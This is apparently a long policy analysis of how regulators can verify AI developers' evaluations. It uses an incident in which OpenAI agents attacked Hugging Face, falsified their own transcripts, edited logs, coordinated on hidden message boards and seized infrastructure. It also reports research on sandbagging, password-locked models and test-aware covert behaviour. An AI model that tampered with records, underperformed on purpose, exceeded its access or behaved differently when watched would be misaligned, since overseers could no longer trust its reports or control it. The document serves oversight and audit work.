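All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, so they probably did not distort the overall account. It is less clear how many the search missed. The investigators know of several, and more skilful falsifications are harder for any search to find. They argue that agents able to falsify records without a trace would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and they saw none. This is reassuring only if the agents improved gradually and the search would have caught those attempts.

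Some agents also edited activity logs within their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The message board was less secure, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages in the period they studied, but had no transcripts from 19 July. They thought a material change was unlikely but could not rule it out. Anyone who receives such records should ask when the developer copied them and who or what could have altered them before then.

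### What the wider dataset changed

The extra transcripts led the investigators to substantially expand and revise their report, redoing all the graphs and most of the analysis. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they could see who had written and read each message, they could follow projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents over several days.

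They also corrected their reading of a term that kept appearing in the messages. It was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others, and they had mistaken it for a stage of a large project.

The investigators learned about the falsified entries only on the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. They found it after following up on that search and running a new one aimed at tampering, and having more data also helped. A checker who had stopped after the first two visits would have had an incomplete account of the attack and no warning that some of the evidence was false.

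### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

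GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no team of people could have covered the material in the time available.

A regulator in the same position could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work. It could also mix transcripts with known falsifications in with the others and count how many of the falsifications the analysis agents find, to estimate the miss rate, at least for falsifications like the ones it planted.

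### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to investigate seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

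The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The limits on scope excluded several events that OpenAI describes in its own technical report on the incident. OpenAI says that agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The investigators did not see this report before publication and had no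 mandate to confirm it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's account also omitted the exact prompt that researchers had given the agents.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. An attestation proves little by itself. It is useful mainly because it commits the developer to a specific statement. If that statement turns out to be false, the developer is less able to explain it as a misunderstanding and, where the law punishes false statements to regulators, is easier to prosecute.

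### Evidence from outside the developer

OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts, so comparing them could not have revealed changes that OpenAI had made consistently to both. Records held by someone else offer a stronger check. Hugging Face investigated the breach before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI contacted it about stolen login credentials that OpenAI's agents had stored, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation also found one of OpenAI's server names and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face dated the end of the intrusion to 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

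Outsiders can sometimes find whole incidents that a developer has not disclosed. The Next Web reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web in late August for signs of unauthorized activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents, which had used the site as another message board in May. OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

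The wiki edits predate the period that METR and Redwood studied, so they do not contradict the estimate of just over 90% coverage, which applied to one message board during one week. A regulator that wanted to know how often OpenAI's agents behaved like this would need a search that the company had not limited to one incident.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Drug and chemical regulators learned not to trust a report just because it looked tidy after a fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company in Northbrook, Illinois, that ran animal studies for other companies. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of the laboratory's report on a long rat study of the painkiller naproxen. FDA investigators visited the laboratory and found that the raw data did not support what the company had reported. The indictment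 in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in 1981, charged Joseph Calandra and three colleagues with making false statements, mail fraud and wire fraud. A jury convicted the three colleagues in 1983.

Recalculating the published figures would not have exposed the fraud, because figures can be internally consistent and still describe something that never happened. The investigators had to compare the report with the notes staff made at the time.

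The FDA responded by issuing rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1978, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted international principles in 1981. *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2023), from BfR, the German government's risk assessment institute, describes GLP as a quality assurance system for planning, carrying out and monitoring non-clinical safety studies. GLP also governs how laboratories record, archive and report their work, so that others can trace a result to its source. According to the European Commission, EU law requires member states to make sure that laboratories comply, and incorporates OECD guidance for facility inspections, in which officials examine how a laboratory works, and study audits, in which they compare a study's report with its raw data.

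A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to write a plan before testing starts, register every run, keep an archive that staff cannot secretly change, and name a person responsible for the study. GLP was designed to guard against dishonest or careless people, but an AI model under test can tamper with the records itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they altered their own transcripts. The developer therefore also has to keep its records where the model cannot reach them.

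### How European regulators verify studies now

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses products such as pesticides and food additives largely from studies that the applicants submit. EFSA's *Refining the methodology for verifying GLP studies* (2024) describes a checklist that the agency tested on about 1,000 studies. Assessors first look for departures from good laboratory practice (GLP), then decide whether any they find make the study scientifically unreliable. EFSA judged the checklist fit for purpose, but measuring how many falsified studies it would miss would require testing it on studies already known to be false.

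EFSA cannot check everything closely, so it applies the checklist to a share of studies outside the pesticide field. In a May presentation, EFSA (2025) explained that it picks studies with problems found in a routine first check and studies from laboratories or countries with a record of violations, then adds others at random. The random selections show how often problems occur in studies that nobody had reason to suspect. Without them, a laboratory that had never been caught could expect to escape close examination.

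EFSA also checks when national inspectors last visited the laboratory. In December 2025, it described a three-year interval as its standard and said it may request a study audit where it needs the national authority to confirm a laboratory's status (EFSA, 2025). CropLife Europe, the pesticide industry's association, objected that the OECD's guidance does not require a three-year interval and that the receiving authority should verify a laboratory's status only if it has concerns (CLE, 2025).

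If inspectors check records only when something raises concern, they can miss competent fraud, because the paperwork will look sound. This favours routine checks, but those can fail too. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes an FDA inspection in May 2010 at the Houston office of Cetero Research, which ran studies for drug companies worldwide. The lead inspector, Patrick Stone, had made many routine visits there over the previous decade. He went this time because a former employee had alleged that the company tampered with records and manipulated test data. In 2011 the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless, but it did not withdraw the drugs that had relied on them or name those drugs.

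## Bias that no reanalysis can remove

A developer can keep complete records, do its arithmetic correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. If its staff chose unsuitable tasks or stopped the model too early, the success rate will be too low, and recounting the same results won't correct it. Reanalysis also can't correct for the coarse answer options in Anthropic's survey.

### The parts of a reported result

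A reported success rate is the rate that matters plus or minus five kinds of error:

reported rate = true rate + design bias − elicitation gap + chance + selective reporting + analysis error

In a test of attacks on computer networks, the true rate is the share of attempts in which a determined attacker using the model would get into a real network. Elicitation is one of the developer's design choices, but it has its own term because researchers have measured its effect directly. The design bias term covers the choice of question, tasks, comparison and model version. Selective reporting is the change from leaving out some runs, and analysis error is the change from miscounting or misscoring the rest.

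An invented example shows how the errors can build up:

| Stage | Success rate | Source of the change | Can reanalysis correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A determined attacker tries a real network | 40% | | |
| The best elicitation, on the developer's tasks | 35% | Design bias (−5) | Partly, by dropping or reweighting faulty tasks |
| The developer's elicitation, with unlimited runs | 10% | Elicitation gap (−25) | No |
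| The developer's 100 runs | 12% | Chance (+2) | No, but the checker can estimate its likely size |
| Staff leave out 5 successful runs | 7.4% (7 of 95) | Selective reporting (−4.6) | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Staff score one success as a failure | 6.3% (6 of 95) | Analysis error (−1.1) | Yes |

A perfect reanalysis would raise the published rate from 6.3% to 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20%. The true rate of 40% is far outside that interval because the interval accounts only for chance. A regulator who read it as the range of the model's plausible abilities would still be wrong, but more confident than before the reanalysis.

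Some errors, such as a task's solution leaking into the training data, can make a model look more capable than it is, but weak elicitation can only lower its score. A properly scored success therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Why the same data cannot separate two explanations

Imagine two worlds. In the first, nobody can get the model above a 10% success rate. In the second, an attacker who gave the model a large computing budget would succeed 40% of the time. The developer tests with a small budget, which gives a 10% success rate in both worlds. The developer runs the test 100 times and gets 10 successes.

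The likelihood of a result is the probability of getting it if a given explanation is true. When each run has a 10% chance of success, the probability of exactly 10 successes in 100 runs is about 13.2%. That probability is the same under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio (one likelihood divided by the other) is 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 1 here, so a regulator who gave the second world a 20% chance before reading the developer's results should still do so afterwards.

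A better analysis of the same data would not help. The checker could break the results down by task, exclude unusual runs or fit a better statistical model, but if the data are equally probable in both worlds, so is the result of any calculation on them. Repeating the developer's test unchanged fails for the same reason. Another million runs at the small budget would estimate the 10% figure very precisely, but the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

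Ten runs with the large budget would be far more informative. If four of them succeeded, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second world would be (0.4/0.1)<sup>4</sup> × (0.6/0.9)<sup>6</sup>, or about 22. The regulator's probability for that world would rise from 20% to 85%.

The argument holds only if the records look the same whether the model lacked the capability or the developer failed to elicit it, and real transcripts may differ. If many runs broke off halfway through a promising attack, a checker has some reason to suspect weak elicitation. So reanalysis can sometimes reveal an elicitation gap, but it gives little idea of the gap's size.

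### How far elicitation moves scores

The size of the gap varies greatly between tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, gave each model far more tokens than usual, had it summarize its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model tried every task five times with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and five times without that feedback.

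They then compared the score at the budget that published tests typically use with the score at their own limit:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
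| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. For the top two benchmarks, the spread was almost as large as the average itself, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A regulator therefore can't correct a developer's score by adding a standard number of points.

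Except on HealthBench, the gains were small only where testers already used large budgets. On HealthBench, a budget over 600 times larger than usual added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer a model submitted instead of the first, the share of answers they classed as high-scoring rose by about 14 points. A checker who saw only the budget result might therefore conclude that the usual HealthBench score was close to the model's limit, even though the model was not fully elicited in other respects.

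Feedback also affected the gain from repeated submissions, which on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. The more relevant figure depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer network usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, whereas someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may wait weeks.

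The cybersecurity tests bore most directly on the kind of claim a regulator would check. McFadyen and colleagues reused UK AISI's results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

The gap may also grow as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A budget that was generous for one model may therefore understate its successor's abilities, even if the developer has not changed the test. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, without training the models or building special software for each benchmark, so a determined user could probably do better. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than differences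 between model versions did.

### Models that underperform deliberately

A larger budget won't help if the model is withholding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging widens the elicitation gap, and the developer may not know it is happening.

Current models can deliberately score low on a test when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, then told the model what accuracy to aim for and compared the two scores. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at scoring low on request.

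It is less clear how often models would deliberately underperform without being prompted to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes how heavily some of the best-known experiments prompted the model. In one, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without the warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a model can respond to such an incentive, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat. A checker with the transcripts would also have caught the underperformance.

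Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave models distracting habits such as switching languages. Because the team had trained the behaviour directly, the models did not need to reason about it in writing. To show that the ability was there, each of these two models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password.

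The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because their distracting behaviors looked suspicious.

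The first team's most effective method was to train a capable model to imitate the outputs of a weaker one. This recreates the two-worlds example in a laboratory. If the imitation were perfect, nobody could distinguish the capable model's transcripts from those of a model that lacked the ability.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Telling sandbagging models from harmless ones matters for judging whether a model is deceptive, but less for choosing its safeguards, since the regulator learns what the model can do either way.

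The contest involved only one base model and one detection team, so it can't give a general detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models with a password than in models that underperform for their own reasons. But a model that had to reason in writing about when to underperform might be easier to catch than those in the contest.

One proposed test for sandbagging uses only the model's answers. A model that guesses on four-option questions should get about 25% right. On 100 questions, it would score 10 or less under one time in a thousand. To score well below 25%, a model has to recognize correct answers and avoid them. Neuropsychologists use the same logic to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems.

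*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this method on small language models instructed to underperform. None of the 12 combinations tested scored significantly below chance. The models tended to favour particular answer positions rather than avoid correct answers. A checker could look for that pattern in existing records, though a more capable model could avoid it by spreading its wrong answers evenly. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that answers were spread almost evenly across positions when the model answered honestly.

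### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem for claims about how a model behaves. If a model acts more honestly when it thinks it is being tested, an honesty test will make it look more honest than it otherwise is.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect in OpenAI's o3. Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone who only recounted the original runs would have confirmed the 13.2%, a little over half the rate found when the test-related reasoning was removed.

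A checker could easily compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, but the results would be hard to interpret. A model is more likely to suspect a test when the scenario is unrealistic, and an unrealistic scenario may change its behaviour for other reasons. Apollo and OpenAI avoided this problem by editing the model's reasoning and leaving the scenario unchanged, but they had to generate new runs.

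The model may also recognize a test without writing that it does. Anthropic used probes and other tools to read Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in its reasoning. A count based on transcripts would therefore have missed most of it, though the tools can also make mistakes. Apollo cites these figures to argue that outside testers like itself should get deeper access.

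Even telling a model that it is in real use may not remove the effect of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on a model built to produce a measurable marker, which appeared more often when the prompt described the scenario as an evaluation. A line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero on every dataset. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. A developer that relied on the deployment wording might wrongly believe it had dealt with evaluation awareness.

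### Industry funding and drug trials

Medicine has a longer record of companies testing their own products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of other studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 64% of industry-sponsored ones would. For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review could not establish a difference.

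The reviewers then checked whether the industry's studies were less well conducted. They found no difference in whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments in advance, kept track of patients, and reported all the outcomes they had measured. The industry's studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is receiving which treatment.

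Standard checks like these test whether a study answered its question reliably. A company can pass them all and still get a misleadingly good result by comparing its new drug with too low a dose of an older one. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a review that lists ways sponsors can influence a study, starting with the framing of the question and the design. A reanalysis could correct later items on the list, such as selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. The review found evidence of spin, since conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies.

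The review can't show how much of the difference comes from design, because companies may sponsor drugs that are more likely to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three that others funded. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

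Oostrom traced most of this effect to companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished. Trial length, dose and patient characteristics explained little of it. A regulator with the power to obtain every trial could therefore correct most of the bias through reanalysis. But Oostrom compared only trials of the same drugs, so the 49% excludes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak competitor. Oostrom found that companies did choose worse comparison drugs, and reanalyzing the results cannot correct for that choice.

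### The RECORD trial of rosiglitazone

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is an unusually clear case because the FDA ordered a thorough reanalysis and the reanalysts published the questions it could not settle. In an analysis of 42 trials, rosiglitazone was associated with 43% higher odds of a heart attack, and in 2007 the drug received a prominent warning on its label. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, was running a large trial called RECORD. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the trial assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone with one of two standard drugs or to the two standard drugs together.

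The main result was reassuring. After an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for hospitalization or death from heart and circulatory disease was 0.99, where 1 means the events happened at the same rate in both groups. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which was too wide to settle the original concern.

RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A doctor who believed the drug was safe might have been slower to investigate chest pain in a patient taking it, or less likely to report a mild heart attack. An FDA advisory committee reviewed the trial in July 2010, and the agency then required GlaxoSmithKline to commission a re-evaluation from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, according to Lopes (2013).

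*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke team searched the original data by computer and by hand and found 2,911 possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes. After the team removed duplicates and false alarms, doctors who did not know which drug each patient had taken judged the remaining 2,210. The team also went back to the clinics for missing records and tried to trace patients who had dropped out.

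The Duke doctors disagreed with the original ones about the cause of death in 21% of the cases both had judged, but the overall results barely moved:

| Outcome | Original hazard ratio | Re-evaluated hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Heart attack | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The reanalysis made it much less likely that the original team had mishandled the events that doctors reported. But Mahaffey and colleagues could not assess heart attacks that nobody had reported, and they say the number of these is unknown. They also had "no mechanism to overcome other potential biases" from the open-label design. Blinding the new judges could not remove any bias introduced years earlier, when doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving as they decided what to investigate and record.

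A small amount of underreporting would have mattered. The re-evaluation counted 68 patients with heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 60 in the comparison group. If doctors had missed ten more in the rosiglitazone group alone, counting them would have raised the hazard ratio to about 1.3. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reanalysis could not detect heart attacks that were missing from the data.

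Mahaffey and colleagues thought that only a large, double-blind randomized trial could give a definitive answer on rosiglitazone and heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline's data could not replace such a trial, and the FDA had put TIDE, a trial of the drug's cardiovascular effects, on hold. *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure* reports that rosiglitazone left the market in Europe, India, New Zealand and South Africa in 2010–11, while American doctors could still prescribe it. The paper describes the American decision as controversial and reports that RECORD informed that decision.

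### Documentation and plans fixed in advance

A developer could reply that its design choices need not be hidden. If it documents them fully and commits to a test plan before seeing any results, a checker can judge how much bias those choices could have caused.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. A developer following it would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which model version it tested and which safeguards were active. It would also describe its elicitation methods, give results under alternative conditions, and state whether it had registered in advance what would disprove its conclusion. With these details, a checker could at least notice that a developer had tested an old version or used a small budget. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the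 quality of the reporting, not of the test.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts should review the answers. These assumptions include that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

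They think a developer may be able to justify the last assumption when the concern is human misuse, provided its testers have more access than the public will, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. They see no way to justify it when the concern is a model acting on its own, partly because the model might deliberately underperform. Training succeeded in Taylor and colleagues' contest, which offers some hope, but only for models that people had taught to underperform.

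The medical evidence suggests that fixing plans in advance reduces bias. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials beforehand. Oostrom found that the sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller afterwards, though other changes at the time may have contributed. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that unregistered drug trials had a suspicious jump in the number of results at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Registration makes it harder to report selectively, for example by hiding a failed trial or switching to a more favorable outcome.

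There is less evidence that documentation corrects a design that favours the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of trials with a full protocol available and 84.0% of those without. For statistical analysis plans, the figures were 89.3% and 87.7%. Neither difference was significant. Only 50 trials lacked a protocol, so the protocol comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. An available protocol may also have been written or changed late. Still, readers can't assume that a published plan makes a sponsor's result neutral.

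In the two-worlds example, the developer could register its small budget, follow the plan exactly and publish every transcript, and it would still get 10 successes in 100 runs in both worlds. Documentation still helps, because it lets the checker work out what the developer did not try and estimate how much difference that might have made.

If the transcripts include token counts, the checker can plot how the success rate rose as the runs went on. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of such a curve by comparing the scores at the full budget and at half the budget. If the rate was 7% at half the budget and 10% at the full budget, it was rising by (10 − 7)/log<sub>10</sub>2, or about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that pace, ten times the budget would give about 20%.

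The checker can also count the failures that ended only because the budget ran out. If there were 30, and all of them would have succeeded with more tokens, the rate would have been 40%. The plausible range for a larger budget is then 10% to 40%, with 20% as a rough central guess. Better tools or further training could raise the upper bound by helping with the other 60 failures. A flat curve would not prove that the model had reached its limit, because a time limit or a cap on steps can also flatten it.

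Whether such a range is good enough depends on the capability threshold. If the threshold is 60%, and the developer has documented that serious attempts at training and better tools made no difference, a regulator could reasonably accept the claim without new runs. If the threshold is 25%, it falls inside the range, so the regulator needs new runs. Based on the documentation, it would make sense to start with a larger budget.

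## Re-running the developer's test with one thing changed

A regulator that needs new runs can re-run the developer's test instead of designing a whole new one. If the developer won't hand over the model, the regulator can write a protocol for the developer to carry out, or send staff to watch the developer run its own test. Each option corrects a different set of errors.

| Option | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves | Access the regulator needs |
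|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | Chance, selective reporting, mistakes in running the test | Design bias, elicitation gap | The same model version, tasks, software and settings |
| Developer's tasks, regulator's elicitation | Elicitation gap | Bias from the question and the tasks | The model, preferably without refusals, plus the tasks and scoring code |
| Hidden tasks of the same kind | Leaked solutions, tuning to known tasks | Bias from the question and the kind of task, elicitation gap | The model and a full description of the developer's tasks |
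| Regulator's protocol, run by the developer | Bias from the question and tasks, part of the elicitation gap | Mistakes or dishonesty in running the test | Complete records, but not the model |
| Witnessed run of the developer's test | Selective reporting, use of the wrong model version | Design bias, elicitation gap | A place in the room and a view of the systems |

### Repeating the test exactly

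Repeating a simple test will often just confirm the developer's figure. The research group Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found no significant difference between its scores and the developers' for any of the leading models it checked.

Random variation limits how much such agreement can prove. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, varying the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything. A regulator who got 75% where a developer had reported 79% would learn almost nothing about the developer's honesty.

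More runs make it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a developer reports 12 successes in 100 runs and the regulator gets 20 in 100. If the true rate were the same for both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. If each side had done 400 runs and got the same percentages, chance would do so about one time in 500. Before it starts, the regulator should decide how large a gap matters and how many runs it needs to detect one.

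A changed model version is easy to miss because the name may stay the same. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% and 53% on the same puzzles at its low and medium settings. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview, with less computing power available and extra training for use in products.

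A regulator who didn't know this might have accused OpenAI of inflating the first result. In a safety test, the greater danger is that the developer tested an earlier, weaker version than the one it released. To check for this, the regulator can ask for a cryptographic hash of the released model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash in the developer's test records.

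Unrecorded settings can also change a score. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through a service that forwards requests to several cloud providers, one provider did not receive the correct instruction about how hard the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Anthropic found that a test environment with no spare memory can shut down during a brief spike in memory use, causing a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

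The rule for scoring missing answers can also change the result. At its highest effort setting, o3 answered only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 would be about 30% if every missing answer were counted as wrong and about 93% if every one were counted as right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the puzzles o3 finished tended to be the easier ones.

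The regulator also needs to note which published figure it is checking. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model. Astra's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal.

### Changing only the elicitation

If the regulator suspects weak elicitation, it can keep the developer's tasks and scoring but use its own prompts, tools and budget. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the scaffold condensed earlier work as a run grew longer.

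The number of attempts can matter just as much. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath on a single attempt. Epoch AI found that it solved 46% at least once in 32 attempts.

The regulator's elicitation may be worse than the developer's because its staff know the model less well, so a lower score might reflect their inexperience. When assessing a claim that a model can't do something, the regulator should give more weight to the higher of two properly scored results.

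### Using hidden tasks

Solutions to a developer's tasks may have leaked into the model's training data, or the developer may have tuned the model on similar tasks. The regulator can check for this by writing new tasks of the same kind and keeping them secret. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on its own software tasks and found the model significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6.

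DeepSeek V4 also did worse on outside tests by CAISI. It looked roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but lagged behind on some that the company had left out, including held-out software tasks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick unflattering ones after seeing the results.

Leaks of test questions into training usually raise a model's score, so they matter less for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous than for a claim that its safeguards work. If a developer has trained its model to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test, the model will pass but may still comply with the same requests in different words.

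A lower score on hidden tasks could also mean that the new tasks are harder. To find out, the regulator can run several other models on both sets and see whether their scores fall by a similar amount.

FrontierMath allows a related check, because OpenAI funded it but has the solutions to only 28 of the 48 private problems in its hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 across two runs (six in each, with four in common). It solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had held back (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). These results show no sign that OpenAI's access helped, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

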